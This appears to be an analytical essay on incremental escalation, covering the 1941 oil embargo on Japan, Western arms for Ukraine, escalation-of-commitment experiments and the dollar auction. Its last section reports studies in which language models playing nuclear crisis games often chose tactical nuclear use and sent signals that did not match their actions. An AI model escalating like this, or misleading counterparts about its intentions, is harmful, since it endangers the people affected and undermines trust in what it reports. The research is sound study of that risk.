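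Joseph Grew, the American ambassador in Tokyo, gave the clearest warnings about Japan's leaders. In December 1939 he wrote that those who hoped to defeat Japan with sanctions were ignoring its psychology, since the Japanese had long experience of hardship and a "do-or-die spirit". In early November 1941 he cabled that Japan had lost most of its commerce and might risk "national hara-kiri" rather than yield to foreign pressure. Acheson later recalled that officials had recognised the danger to the Indies but felt that "no rational Japanese" could expect an attack on America to end in anything but disaster. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, had similarly predicted in 1940 that Tokyo would burn to the ground three times.

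Roosevelt had been advised against an embargo. He resisted one on 18 July and again on 24 July, and the quota he approved a week later would have let Japan keep buying oil. The navy had warned against stopping the oil, and Washington did not formally adopt that policy until late September, two months after the trade had stopped. Until then, officials had been deciding whether to release the money for particular shipments, and blocking any one shipment was unlikely to start a war.

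## Western weapons for Ukraine since 2022

Russia has thousands of nuclear warheads and has repeatedly warned Western governments not to arm Ukraine. In the nearly five years since the invasion of February 2022, those governments have sent Ukraine increasingly powerful weapons in small steps, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon. This is the strongest counterexample to the claim about AI advisers.

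Janice Gross Stein's *Escalation Management in Ukraine* (2023) describes American policy in the first fifteen months of the war as "learning by doing". Officials took a small step, waited to see how Russia reacted, and took another if Russia only complained.

### Five limits and a growing list of weapons

Around the time of the invasion, President Joe Biden set five conditions. The United States did not seek a war between NATO and Russia. It would not send troops to Ukraine or attack Russian forces unless Russia attacked the United States or an ally. It would not try to remove Vladimir Putin, and it would not encourage or enable Ukraine to strike beyond its borders. Any Russian use of nuclear weapons would have severe consequences. Biden also refused to enforce a no-fly zone over Ukraine, because American and Russian pilots might have shot at each other.

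Within these limits the list of weapons grew. The entries up to May 2023 draw mainly on Stein.

| Date | Step | Objection beforehand | Russia's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | Javelin anti-tank and Stinger anti-aircraft missiles | Putin threatened outsiders with consequences "such as they have never seen" | Called arms convoys legitimate targets, but did not attack those coming from NATO countries |
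| June 2022 | HIMARS rocket artillery, with a range of about 80 km | The rockets might hit Russia itself | Protests, and missile strikes on new targets in Ukraine |
| January 2023 | British, German and American tanks | Moscow called the idea "extremely dangerous" | Protests |
| May 2023 | British Storm Shadow missiles, with a range of 250 km | Moscow had warned against anything that outranged HIMARS, and had threatened "judgment day" over an attack on Crimea | No action outside Ukraine |
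| May 2023 | Training on F-16 fighters, which arrived in mid-2024 | Moscow spoke of a "colossal risk" | Protests |
| October 2023 | First use of American ATACMS missiles, against Russian troops in Ukraine | Moscow had warned against it in September | Putin called the delivery "another mistake" |
| June 2024 | Permission to fire Western rockets at targets just inside Russia | Moscow had ruled this out a year earlier | Putin told the West to reread Russia's nuclear doctrine |
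| November 2024 | Permission to fire ATACMS deeper into Russia | Putin had said this would put NATO at war with Russia | A revised nuclear doctrine, and a new missile fired at the city of Dnipro |

Some of the steps were smaller than the table suggests. France promised light wheeled tanks before any country promised heavy ones. Britain sent a missile with a range of 250 km while Russia was objecting to an American one with a range of 300 km.

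Russia made nuclear threats to keep Western forces out, limit outside support, and make Ukraine give in, according to Kingston Reif's *The Effectiveness of Russian Nuclear Signaling in the Ukraine War* (2026). Ukraine has not given in. CNA (2025), an American defence research organisation, found that the threats deterred direct intervention but did not stop the supply of weapons. Peace Research Center Prague's *Chronological tracing of nuclear signalling between Russia and NATO during Ukraine war* (2025) classifies most of the Russian statements as attempts to raise fears of an uncontrollable nuclear risk, rather than as explicit threats.

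### The alarm of autumn 2022

The most serious known nuclear scare came in the autumn of 2022. Ukrainian troops broke through near Kharkiv, in the northeast, in September and were also pushing the Russians back towards Kherson in the south. American intelligence then overheard senior Russian commanders discussing when and how they might use a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller type meant for the battlefield. Putin reportedly took no part in the conversation. Officials in Washington were reading about it by mid-October. Around then Sergei Shoigu, Russia's defence minister, told his American counterpart that Ukraine planned to use a dirty bomb, which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives. Many people in the West took this as a pretext for a Russian attack, although Stein cites limited evidence that Russian generals believed the claim.

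Washington tried to reduce the nuclear risk in several ways at once. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke at length by telephone with his Russian counterpart, Valery Gerasimov, about when Russia would use nuclear weapons. Gerasimov's answers matched the narrow conditions in Russia's published doctrine. International inspectors went to Ukraine and found no dirty bomb. The CIA's director warned the head of Russian foreign intelligence of the consequences of nuclear use, and Germany's chancellor persuaded Xi Jinping to oppose it publicly. American officials also signalled that they would answer a tactical nuclear weapon with a severe conventional attack, not a nuclear one. On 27 October Putin said that there was no point, "neither political nor military", in using a nuclear weapon in Ukraine.

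The Russian army's loss of ground set off this alarm, not a new weapon, though weapons that had arrived months before were partly responsible for that loss. Officials who waited a few weeks after each delivery could see how Moscow reacted to the delivery itself. But its effect on the battlefield, and Moscow's reaction to that effect, might come much later, when officials would already have approved further steps.

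### The doctrine and missile of November 2024

In September 2024 Washington was reconsidering its ban on Ukraine firing long-range Western missiles into Russia. Putin warned that lifting the ban would put NATO directly at war with Russia and change the nature of the conflict. A column in the Taipei Times (2024) called the threat more explicit than earlier ones but unconvincing unless Putin himself escalated.

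Biden lifted the ban in November, and Putin did escalate. On 19 November Putin approved a new nuclear doctrine. The 2020 version had allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack only when "the very existence of the state is in jeopardy". The new one required only a critical threat to the sovereignty or territory of Russia or its ally Belarus. It also treated a conventional attack by any country with a nuclear power's support as a joint attack by both, which covered Ukraine's Western-backed attacks on Russia.

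Two days later Russia fired an Oreshnik, a new ballistic missile, at Dnipro. Ynetnews' *Near NATO border, Putin stages show of force with 'meteorite missile'* reports that it hit an abandoned factory and that Moscow called the attack a test. The Oreshnik can carry nuclear or conventional warheads and reach any target in Europe. The Independent's *Russia's use of its hypersonic missile in western Ukraine* notes that nobody can tell which kind it is carrying until it lands.

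Stein had anticipated something like this in 2023. She wrote that since Russia's verbal threats had failed, its leaders might conclude that they also had to act, such as by going on high alert or moving warheads out of storage. The doctrine and the missile were milder than that, but they showed that Russia was also learning from the sequence.

### The record to late 2026

Russia used the Oreshnik again in January 2026, near Lviv and about 60 km from the Polish border. Much of the Western aid passes through a base on the other side of that border. Russia had also deployed the missile in Belarus, where it already kept tactical nuclear weapons.

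By August, talks to end the war had failed. People close to the Kremlin told Bloomberg that Russia was considering heavier conventional strikes on Kyiv, according to Meduza's *Kremlin sources tell Bloomberg that Putin is preparing to escalate the war* (2026). They also said that a growing number of Russian officials thought Putin might eventually use a tactical nuclear weapon. Bloomberg saw no sign of preparations, and Alexander Gabuev, who directs the Carnegie Russia Eurasia Center in Berlin, called the risk extremely low.

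In late September Russia's foreign ministry sent NATO countries a letter about Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. VOA's *Russia's Putin reiterates nuclear threat against NATO* describes it as a warning that Russia might use nuclear weapons if the alliance tried to cut the region off. Putin denied that the letter mentioned nuclear weapons. But The Moscow Times' *Putin Says World Is Living Through a Dangerous Moment* (2026) reports that on 1 October he said a direct attack on Kaliningrad would "inevitably and immediately" raise the question of using every weapon Russia had. In November German media reported Western assessments that Russia meant to put a nuclear weapon into orbit before the end of the year.

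Ukraine was attacking Russia on a scale that would have seemed reckless in 2022. It carried out nearly 500 strikes on Russian targets more than 500 km away between January and 20 November 2026, more than in the first four years of the war combined, according to Enikos' *Ουκρανία* (2026). Some drones reached Siberia. Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's security council, wrote in a law journal that Ukraine and NATO had "formally" already created situations in which Russia considers a nuclear strike. He also stressed the president's restraint, according to Republic World's *Nuclear Threat From Space?*, which quotes the article. If Medvedev was right that the formal conditions had been met, Russia's actual threshold for considering a nuclear strike was different from its written one.

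### Why small steps might be safer

The case for small steps is that each one reveals something about the rival's threshold, and a government can stop when it sees trouble. In March 2022 nobody in Washington knew which weapons Russia would tolerate. A year later officials were more confident that they could distinguish support that would only outrage Russia from support that would provoke a worse response.

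The invented odds used for the bombing of North Vietnam can also be applied to ten increases in Western aid. There is an even chance that Russia never fights the West, and otherwise the threshold at which it would fight is equally likely to lie at any step. Making all ten increases then carries a 50% risk of war at any pace. Going slowly reduces the risk only if the governments get a warning and stop before they reach the threshold. If Russia gives a clear sign one step early four times out of five, perhaps by moving warheads out of storage, and the governments heed it, the risk falls to 14%. Of this, 5% comes from a threshold at the first step, which no earlier sign could reveal, and 9% comes from later thresholds that Russia doesn't signal.

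Russia's warnings did little to show which steps were dangerous, because it objected to nearly everything. It made 24 official statements about red lines in 2022 and 15 more in 2023. Washington learned more from the movement of nuclear weapons and from Gerasimov's answers on the telephone. Small steps are safest against a rival who shows alarm gradually, and they offer much less protection if the rival tolerates a lot in silence and then attacks.

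Gradual delivery may have a second advantage, which is psychological. In a review of Stein's article, James Davis (2024, *Article Review 167*) asks why slow delivery should matter, since a perfectly rational government in Moscow would reach the same view of Western aid whether it learned of it gradually or all at once. But psychologists have found that people measure losses from a reference point and take larger risks to avoid a big loss. If conditions worsen slowly, people get used to each new position and measure the next loss from there. Salami tactics work this way, and they depend on the rival's leaders not adding up the small steps. By August 2026 Moscow seemed to be adding them up. Bloomberg's sources said that it increasingly regarded Ukrainian strikes as attacks by the NATO countries that supplied the weapons and intelligence.

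Stopping the escalation has also become harder. Western governments could halt their own deliveries, and in March 2025 the Trump administration paused arms and intelligence for about a week. But Ukraine now builds long-range weapons itself. Hindustan Times' *Russia-Ukraine tensions rising?* reports that Ukraine first used its FP-7 ballistic missile in combat around the time of Putin's October speech. Putin said that Ukraine could not strike deep inside Russia without Western help, so Washington may still have some control through the intelligence it shares, but it no longer decides the pace of escalation alone.

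### The cost of going slowly

Critics argue that the caution helped Russia. After HIMARS arrived, Russian forces moved command posts and supply depots out of its range. Eleven months passed before Storm Shadow could reach them. *For as Long as It Works* (Tõnis Idarand, 2025) says that the West set red lines for itself and that Ukraine has suffered heavily for them. *The Failure of ‘Escalation Management’* (Sergiy Solodkyy, 2024) argues that Western fear of Russia deepened and lengthened the war.

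Stein accepts that shortages and training time would have slowed deliveries anyway, because Ukraine was firing shells and missiles faster than Western factories could replace them. But neither explains Washington's refusal to send long-range missiles, which was a deliberate choice to limit the risk.

Some critics go further, and The Liberal Patriot's *Against Escalation Management* argues that fine-tuning the aid raises the risk it is supposed to lower. A longer war does create more opportunities for a crisis like that of October 2022. But Stein thinks the danger would be greatest if Russia faced a serious defeat, which the flood of weapons they wanted in the spring of 2022 was meant to produce. The critics' policy might have shortened the period of risk but made its worst moment more dangerous. Many critics answer that Putin never intended to use a nuclear weapon because that would damage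 his relations with China and India. Stein replies that nobody has good enough access to Putin to know.

### Past thresholds and future ones

Stein herself makes the most damaging objection to learning by doing, which is that leaders may "overlearn" from success and grow too confident that the next small step will also be safe. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, told her that with small steps "most likely you will not know that you have crossed the red line". In 1966, Ball had warned Johnson against making the same inference about China.

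Russia's red line in Ukraine is unknown and, worse, it can move. A missile that Moscow tolerates while its army is advancing might be intolerable during a retreat. Putin himself may not know what he would do if he thought he was losing, since people sometimes discover their preferences only by acting. The American successes may also have moved the line. CNA found that because Western governments kept ignoring Russia's nuclear threats, Russian military thinkers began to argue for measures that would make such threats believable again.

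Russia may also be learning by doing. According to CBS News' *U.S. intelligence agencies warn Putin could test NATO by authorizing provocative actions*, American intelligence agencies judged in 2026 that Moscow was increasingly willing to approve provocations on NATO territory to test the alliance. When both sides test each other in small steps, each may see the other's next step as a reaction to its own.

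### Russia's ways out

Russia differed from a cornered rival mainly in that it could stop fighting. If Putin had ordered his troops home at any time since 2022, Western armies would not have followed them, and under Biden's conditions Washington would not have tried to overthrow him. He could also have sought a settlement that let Russia keep some of the land it had taken. Defeat would have been embarrassing, but he controlled Russian television well enough to present many outcomes as a victory.

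Putin could also keep fighting. That was not an exit from the war, but it meant that Russia never faced a deadline like the one Japan's shrinking oil stocks imposed in 1941. When his army retreated in 2022, Putin mobilised 300,000 men. Meduza's *Kremlin says Russia doesn’t need military escalation* (2026) reports that his spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said in August 2026 that Russia "simply doesn't need" escalation, since its army was advancing anyway. The Western weapons made conquest slower and more expensive without making withdrawal much harder.

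Some of these ways out may have narrowed by 2026. UNN's fuller account of the Bloomberg report, *Putin is considering the possibility of launching more powerful strikes on Kyiv*, cites sources who said the Kremlin believed it had already made concessions, each of which had weakened its position, and saw few alternatives to escalation. If the Kremlin does believe this, it doubts, as Japan's leaders did, that yielding would end the pressure. But people close to the Kremlin also have a reason to sound desperate, because the nuclear threats are meant to frighten the West. George Perkovich (2026) argues more generally that vague talk about nuclear danger gives more power to those who want to exploit it. On 1 October Putin rejected a halt to long-range strikes but said he was open to talks involving China and the United States, according to The Straits Times' *World living through a dangerous moment,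 says Putin* (2026).

### How far Washington watched the whole series

Biden's officials saw more of the series of steps than Johnson's had before the landing at Da Nang. The five conditions gave them a limit against which to judge any request, and they took Russia's reaction to each weapon into account when considering the next. Milley said that every move had to be "deliberately thought through to its logical conclusion". Officials also ran an exercise on how to respond if Russia used a tactical nuclear weapon. The exercise exposed disagreements among them and helped produce the plan for a conventional reply.

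Ukraine asked for weapons, Washington refused or hesitated, and some months later it often agreed. By February 2023, much of what had been off limits a year earlier was on its way or promised. Stein does not describe any overall plan for the weapons.

One of the five conditions, Biden's statement that the United States would not enable Ukraine to strike beyond its borders, weakened in the same way. By mid-2023 American officials were saying privately that they would not object if Ukraine did so with its own weapons. In June 2024 Ukraine could fire American rockets just across the border, and in November ATACMS much further. Each change was easier to defend than dropping the condition outright would have been. The condition that kept American and Russian forces from fighting each other held throughout, and it probably did more for safety than the careful limits on missile range.

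### How near it came

Peace between nuclear powers is weak evidence that the risk was small. If one observer in 2022 put the chance of nuclear use during the war at 1% and another put it at 20%, both would have expected it not to happen. Someone who trusted them equally at the start should now be only about 55% confident that the first was right.

The record also fits several explanations for why Russia has not used a nuclear weapon. Putin may never have considered it, or he may have considered it and feared the American or Chinese response. Biden's restraint may have mattered, or Russia's army may have recovered in time. In 2023, Stein declined to conclude that American policy had deterred Russia, because there was no direct evidence of Russian intentions. An overheard conversation among generals shows that some of them discussed nuclear use, but not how seriously. Americans learned only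 about thirty years after the Cuban missile crisis that Soviet forces on the island had tactical nuclear warheads at the time.

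## Experiments on people who decide or approve in small steps

Psychologists can stage a small decision hundreds of times and change one condition at a time, whereas nobody can rerun July 1965 with a president who had not approved the earlier steps. Since the 1970s they have studied why people keep putting money into failing projects, and they have tested remedies that resemble review, such as handing the decision to somebody new. A few have studied whether reviewers overlook gradual change, a question closer to the claim about AI advisers.

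### Staw's experiment and its replications

Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, asked 240 business students to play the financial officer of a company in decline. The company had $10 million to invest in one of its two divisions, consumer products or industrial products. Some students chose the division themselves, and others learned that another officer had already chosen. Staw then showed them five years of results. In some versions the chosen division had recovered while the other kept declining, and in the rest the results were reversed. Finally, each student divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

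The students who had picked the failing division gave it about two thirds of the new money, while every other group gave the division originally chosen less than half. Staw explained the result as self-justification. In his view, people whose choice is failing can either admit the mistake or try to make the choice succeed, and investing more money lets them keep trying.

Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues repeated the experiment with 400 Americans recruited online, using much the same materials (*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, 2025). The table shows how much of the $20 million, on average, went to the division that had received the first investment.

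| First decision | Staw's students | Dhanda's participants |
|---|---|---|
| Own choice, turned out badly | $13.07 million | $8.41 million |
| Own choice, turned out well | $9.18 million | $11.49 million |
| Someone else's choice, turned out badly | $9.43 million | $6.99 million |
| Someone else's choice, turned out well | $8.35 million | $9.02 million |

In both experiments, people stuck with the first decision more when they had made it themselves than when they had inherited it. The difference was 0.49 standard deviations in the original and 0.41 in the replication. An effect of 0.41 is modest. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had made the first decision would put in more about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

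Unlike Staw's students, who had favoured failing divisions, Dhanda's participants favoured successful ones. Participants who had chosen a division that then failed moved most of the new money to the other division, but they moved $1.42 million less than those who had inherited the failing division from someone else. That gap is the closest the new data come to showing escalation of commitment, but Dhanda and colleagues do not report it among the statistically significant differences between pairs of groups. Staw's theory also implies that responsibility should matter most after a failure. The replication did not support this, and the gap was if anything wider after a success, at $2.47 million.

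An earlier replication by Michał Białek, Michał Węgrzyn and Ethan Meyers, published in Economics and Business Review (2021), found even less evidence of escalation. Its 365 Polish-speaking participants divided the money in much the same way whether or not they had made the first decision. They too gave more to whichever division was doing well. But the researchers left out the short justification that Staw's students wrote when they were responsible for the first choice, because writing about a choice also makes people remember it better. If escalation comes from self-justification, writing the justification, which officials do regularly in their jobs, may have been part of what caused it.

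The older evidence is also mixed. Singer and Singer (1986) repeated only the condition in which Staw's students had escalated, and their participants either cut the failing division's share or split the money evenly. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996) reported that responsibility and bad results both contributed to escalation in a sample of 257 undergraduates, but neither was necessary. Białek and colleagues list a study of simulated management decisions that found the effect, one in marketing that did not, and one that found it among German but not Chinese participants.

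Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012), in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, combined more than 35 years of research on the causes of escalation in a meta-analysis. They found no difference in escalation between studies in which participants made the first decision and studies in which they were merely told that they had made it. This is odd, because people should feel more responsible for a choice they actually made. The review also predates both of the close replications, and it cannot be much better than the studies it combines.

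### Justifying a choice or simply liking it

In *Preference-based escalation*, Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey offer a simpler explanation of why people stick with their own decisions. People who choose a division usually think it is the better one, whereas only some of those who inherit the choice would have made it themselves.

Suppose that everyone puts $12 million into the division they like better and $8 million into the other, and that nobody cares who made the first decision. People who made the first choice will give the division they chose $12 million. People who inherited the choice will give that division $12 million if they agree with it and $8 million if they don't, so if half agree, they will give it $10 million on average. An experimenter would see a responsibility effect of $2 million, about the size of the one Dhanda and colleagues found, even though nobody was trying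 to justify an earlier decision.

Sleesman and colleagues found that preferences matter, but they thought the effect too small to explain all of the responsibility effect. If officials escalate to defend their own past decisions, a colleague who didn't make those decisions should do better. But a colleague who shares their belief in the policy will approve the same steps if that belief is why they escalate. Gelb and Betts wrote that nearly everyone in 1960s Washington shared the goal of not losing Vietnam, so replacing one reviewer with another might have changed very little.

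Most of these experiments used imaginary money, but *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* (Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer, 2023) used real money in a card game based on poker. Players faced a computer and paid to reveal each further card, and the price doubled from 10 points to 160 over five stages. In half of the rounds, the computer had already placed the early bets. The 51 people in the first experiment were more likely to continue when they had placed the earlier bets themselves, which supports Staw's account of responsibility.

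But players were also more likely to quit late in a round than early in it. The rising price must explain some of this, but players were still judging each bet. They knew what the next card would cost, and they were less likely to pay for it when the cards already showing made a loss more probable. Governments seldom know so exactly what their next step will require.

### New decision-makers

The standard advice for preventing escalation of commitment is to hand the project to someone new, and the evidence for it is only moderate. *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions for the Management*, by Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, tested the advice in a working organisation because most of the research behind it had used students. The study found conditional support for having one person start a project and another decide whether to continue it.

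*Banking on Commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) examines commercial lending. When the lender monitored its staff more closely or gave a borrower to a different decision-maker, staff were less likely to escalate their commitment to that borrower. But some staff avoided the scrutiny by not downgrading borrowers who had become riskier, and then became more committed to them. A review of a series of recommendations would have the same weakness if it started only when somebody classed a step as escalatory, because whoever wants the step approved has a reason to class it as routine.

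It is also unclear how long the benefit of bringing in a new decision-maker lasts. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a database of replications, records a 2022 paper by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt on whether changing the person responsible reduces escalation. The database classes the outcome as mixed, and the first of the two experiments found no evidence of "temporal stability". A newcomer who approves one step has a past decision to defend when the next one arrives, so in a dispute with weekly recommendations the benefit might last a week.

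Newcomers may take on their predecessors' commitments. Białek and colleagues mention research in which people were more willing to keep eating a bland cake because somebody else had spent time and money on it. They considered whether their own participants had adopted the earlier officer's decision in this way, but rejected the idea because participants did not favour the failing division.

Doerflinger and colleagues found that players who were not responsible for the earlier bets were more likely to make the opposite mistake and give up too early. In two of the experiments, an algorithm sometimes placed the early bets, choosing the best ones the odds allowed. Players who took over these good positions were still less likely to continue than players who had placed their own bets. In a dispute between nuclear powers, stopping too soon might mean abandoning a sanction that was about to work,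 which does harm, but usually less than war.

Officials might be less willing to drop a policy that came from a machine than this result suggests, because the players had no say in the algorithm's bets. An official approves an AI adviser's recommendations and may have to defend them before a committee, so by the third or fourth step the policy is probably the official's too.

### Accountability and the wish to do something

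Another proposed remedy is to hold people accountable for how they reach a decision as well as for how it turns out. The idea is that officials judged only on results have a reason to gamble on a late recovery, while those judged on their reasoning can stop without disgrace. Itamar Simonson and Staw reported in 1992 that this kind of accountability reduced escalation. In a 2021 replication, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues followed the original materials as closely as they could and did not get the original effects, so they ran a second experiment that made participants more strongly accountable. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* lists the two-study replication as failed.

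Holding people accountable for how they decide would do little to prevent incremental escalation, because each step has a good reason behind it. An official who had to explain how she approved an export restriction could show a sound memorandum, a legal opinion and a record of the discussion.

How a choice is worded can also matter. In *When Action-Inaction Framing Leads to Higher Escalation of Commitment*, Feldman and Wong (2018) asked people to imagine running a firm that had spent $5 million of a planned $10 million on a device to hide aircraft from radar, then learned that a competitor was already selling a better one. In one version, the project would end unless they acted to release more money, while in the other it would continue unless they acted to stop it.

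Across four experiments, people were more willing to continue a project when continuing required action than when it required none. One might expect the opposite, since stopping a project that continues by default takes effort. In the first experiment, willingness to continue averaged 57 on a scale of 100 when action was required and 40 when it was not. The gap was smaller in the other three, and in the second it could have been chance, but the combined effect was 0.37 standard deviations, nearly as large as the responsibility effect in the replication of Staw.

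Feldman and Wong think that bad news makes people want to do something, almost regardless of what. They cite an experiment about two football coaches who both lose a match, one after changing his team and one after leaving it alone. In the experiment, 78% of people thought the coach who had made changes would feel more regret. When both teams had also lost their previous match, 31% thought so.

Feldman and Wong found in a preliminary test that people were far less inclined to act after good news than after bad. The oil embargo of 1941 went on for months because officials did nothing, and Acheson's committee had received no bad news. Japan had not yet retaliated for the embargo and had proposed a meeting between the two leaders. A policy that continues by default is therefore most likely to go unnoticed while it seems to be working.

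The same tendency makes people favour the next measure after a setback. When a rival defies a demand, the adviser recommends a new action, and restraint looks like doing nothing. Ball suspected this in May 1964, when he asked whether officials wanted to bomb North Vietnam merely because they had no other ideas. An adviser that always offered a new measure, and never the option of pausing, would get more approvals than its arguments justified.

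### The dollar auction

*The Dollar Auction game* (Shubik, 1971) describes a game in which two people compete, unlike in Staw's experiment, and draw each other into bidding more. An auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder must also pay his bid and gets nothing.

Suppose that Ann and Ben raise each other by five cents at a time. The table shows some of the decisions they will face.

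| Whose turn | Own last bid | If she or he stops | Next bid | If the other then stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | $0.45 | Loses 45 cents | $0.55 | Gains 45 cents |
| Ben | $0.90 | Loses 90 cents | $1.00 | Breaks even |
| Ann | $0.95 | Loses 95 cents | $1.05 | Loses 5 cents |
| Ann | $2.35 | Loses $2.35 | $2.45 | Loses $1.45 |

Whether the bidding is at 55 cents or $2.45, each raise adds ten cents to the bidder's own bid and, if it ends the auction, leaves the bidder 90 cents better off than stopping would have. If Ann plans to raise once more and then quit, the raise is a good bet whenever Ben is more than 10% likely to give up. A reviewer who saw only the current bids and the proposed raise would approve it every time. If Ben stops after Ann's last bid in the table, the auctioneer will have collected $4.85 for the one-dollar prize.

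The reviewer has left out that Ben is doing the same sum. O'Neill (1986), in *International Escalation and the Dollar Auction*, worked out what two bidders would do if both reasoned all the way to the end. If each has $2.50 and they bid in units of five cents, the first should open at 60 cents and the other should say nothing. The argument runs backwards from the last possible bid:

1. Nobody can beat a bid of $2.50. A bidder who has already bid $1.55 would rather jump to $2.50 than stop, because he would pay another 95 cents and receive a dollar.
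2. A bid of $1.55 therefore wins as well. The opponent knows that the bidder would go to $2.50 if challenged, and getting there first would cost the opponent at least a dollar more.
3. By the same reasoning, a bidder at 60 cents would rather jump to $1.55 than stop, since that too costs 95 cents more.
4. So an opening bid of 60 cents wins. An opponent who has bid nothing would have to go straight to $1.55 to beat it, which is more than the dollar is worth.

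The opening bidder makes 40 cents, and the bidding does not escalate. O'Neill concluded that the dollar auction traps only people who fail to think ahead, unlike the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who each reason correctly both end up worse off. Leininger (1989) re-examined the game in *Escalation and Cooperation in Conflict Situations* and found further strategies for the bidders.

O'Neill compared the auction to international conflict, where governments also commit resources they will not get back. His solution resembles a review of the series, since the bidder judges the first bid by where the bidding could go. But it requires very exact information about both sides' limits. The solution gives an opening bid of 95 cents if both bidders have $2.85 but 5 cents if both have $2.90, and states don't know each other's limits that precisely. It also assumes that each side cares only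 about its own gains and losses. A government that would give something up to see its rival lose may keep bidding.

A government could still use a cruder version of the argument. Before committing anything, it could ask what it would do if the other side never stopped, and set a limit while it could still withdraw without loss. Robert Johnson's group recommended something like this before the bombing of North Vietnam.

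### Do reviewers miss gradual change?

None of these experiments tests the claim's central assumption that a reviewer will accept in small steps what she would have refused all at once. The closest evidence comes from research on dishonesty, where people often speak of a slippery slope.

The best-known experiments on how observers judge gradual misconduct, published by Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman in 2009, are no longer usable. According to Many Co-Authors' *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed*, a page where Gino's co-authors account for the data in their joint papers, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and Bazerman had never had access to the raw data. In February 2025, Bazerman wrote that he had taken part in a direct replication of one study, that it did not confirm the original result, and that he no longer stood by the paper's claims.

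In a separate test in *Why Financial Executives Do Bad Things*, Rose, Rose and colleagues (2020) asked auditors to evaluate decisions by financial executives, some of which came at the end of a series of small indiscretions. Whether the misreporting had grown gradually made no difference to the auditors' assessments.

The auditors were no more lenient when the misconduct had grown gradually, which counts against the idea that gradual change makes reviewers less vigilant. But they were no more suspicious either, although a series of small indiscretions should worry an auditor. The claim about AI advisers requires only that reviewers give the earlier steps no weight, not that small steps make them less vigilant. The claim would predict this null result, but one such result can't show that reviewers generally disregard earlier steps.

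The auditors did react to the chief financial officer's manner, and thought fraud more likely when the officer set a negative tone. In the companion experiment, though, executives were willing to misreport when the officer was kind to employees and relaxed about earnings, and a negative tone did not help turn minor indiscretions into misreporting, so the auditors were watching for the wrong sign. The tone of a series of moderate, well-argued recommendations might similarly reassure the officials reviewing them.

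Researchers who have studied wrongdoers, rather than the people who check on them, disagree about whether small steps make serious wrongdoing more likely. *The Slippery Slope* (2015) argues that small misdeeds make larger ones easier because people learn to excuse themselves as they go. *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* reports the opposite from four experiments. Participants were more likely to commit a severely corrupt act when they could do so immediately than when they had worked up to it through minor ones. If this holds more widely, some people who would refuse a series of slightly worse steps will take one large step. Kennedy and Johnson mostly did the reverse, repeatedly rejecting the largest proposals and accepting smaller ones. But they had to justify each increase to other people, while people involved in bribery hope never to have to explain it.

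### Steps that seem to work

Nearly all research on escalation of commitment concerns failure. Feldman and Wong define it as requiring money or effort already spent, bad news about the results, and a choice between going on and stopping. This fits the United States in Vietnam from 1965 fairly well, but not the scenario with the AI adviser, in which the early steps appear to succeed and every report that reaches officials is good news. They impose a sanction, and the rival protests but does nothing. They send ships, and the rival's ships keep their distance.

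The failed replications weaken the claim less than they seem to, and may even support it. Both groups of replicators found that people put more money into whatever was doing well, and Dhanda's participants gave the most to successes they had chosen themselves. This is sensible for an investor. Officials who behaved the same way would approve further pressure because the last measure had worked, without any wish to recover past losses or save face. Their mistake would be in what they counted as success. American officials made that mistake about China in 1950, and perhaps again about Japan's offer of talks in August 1941.

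Participants in Staw's experiment received honest accounts of how each division was doing. But a government under pressure has reasons to hide its alarm and its plans. Apart from the loss of oil, the measures that cornered Japan produced no sign of damage until it attacked. No experimenter has had to model this, because a division of an imaginary company has no threshold beyond which it strikes back.

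The options for stopping also differ. A participant who keeps funding a failing division wastes the company's money but doesn't close off anyone else's choices. The dollar auction has a second player, but stopping is expensive for Ben because of his own last bid, and he can still pay it and leave at any point. Staw's task is less like a government's decision in one respect, because his students had to spend all of the $20 million and could only choose where, while a government can decline to spend anything.

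A direct test of the claim would give reviewers a series of recommendations against a rival, each defensible and each followed by a calm report. Some reviewers would see one recommendation at a time, some would also see the earlier ones, and some would see a list of the ways the rival could still back down. The experimenter would secretly track those ways and record whether each group stopped before none were left. A comparison group would need to see the whole programme at the start, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the reviewers had missed the danger or had understood it and gone ahead, as Johnson's officials did in July 1965.

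## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Nobody appears to have run that test with an AI adviser, but researchers have put language models into invented nuclear crises and recorded their choices. Two early studies in 2024, led by Juan-Pablo Rivera and Max Lamparth, found that the models of the time were prone to sudden escalation and could be more aggressive than human experts. Newer studies, which use stronger models and in one case much longer games, offer some evidence on whether such systems have the steady bias towards pressure that would lead an adviser to gradually corner a rival.

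### Payne's games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play against each other as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two states loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, with one having far more warheads and the other far more troops.

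On each turn, a model assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's move, and then produced a public signal of what it would do and an action, which did not have to match the signal. Both sides moved at once, so neither could see the other's move first. They chose their actions from a list of 30, which ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the rival's capital and cities. Payne gave each option a number between -95 and 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions.

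Payne also added accidents. Whenever a model took a nuclear-level step, even a signal, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with a step one to three rungs higher. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. No model told its opponent that a move had been unintended, and the opponents treated the accidents as deliberate.

| | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
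|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
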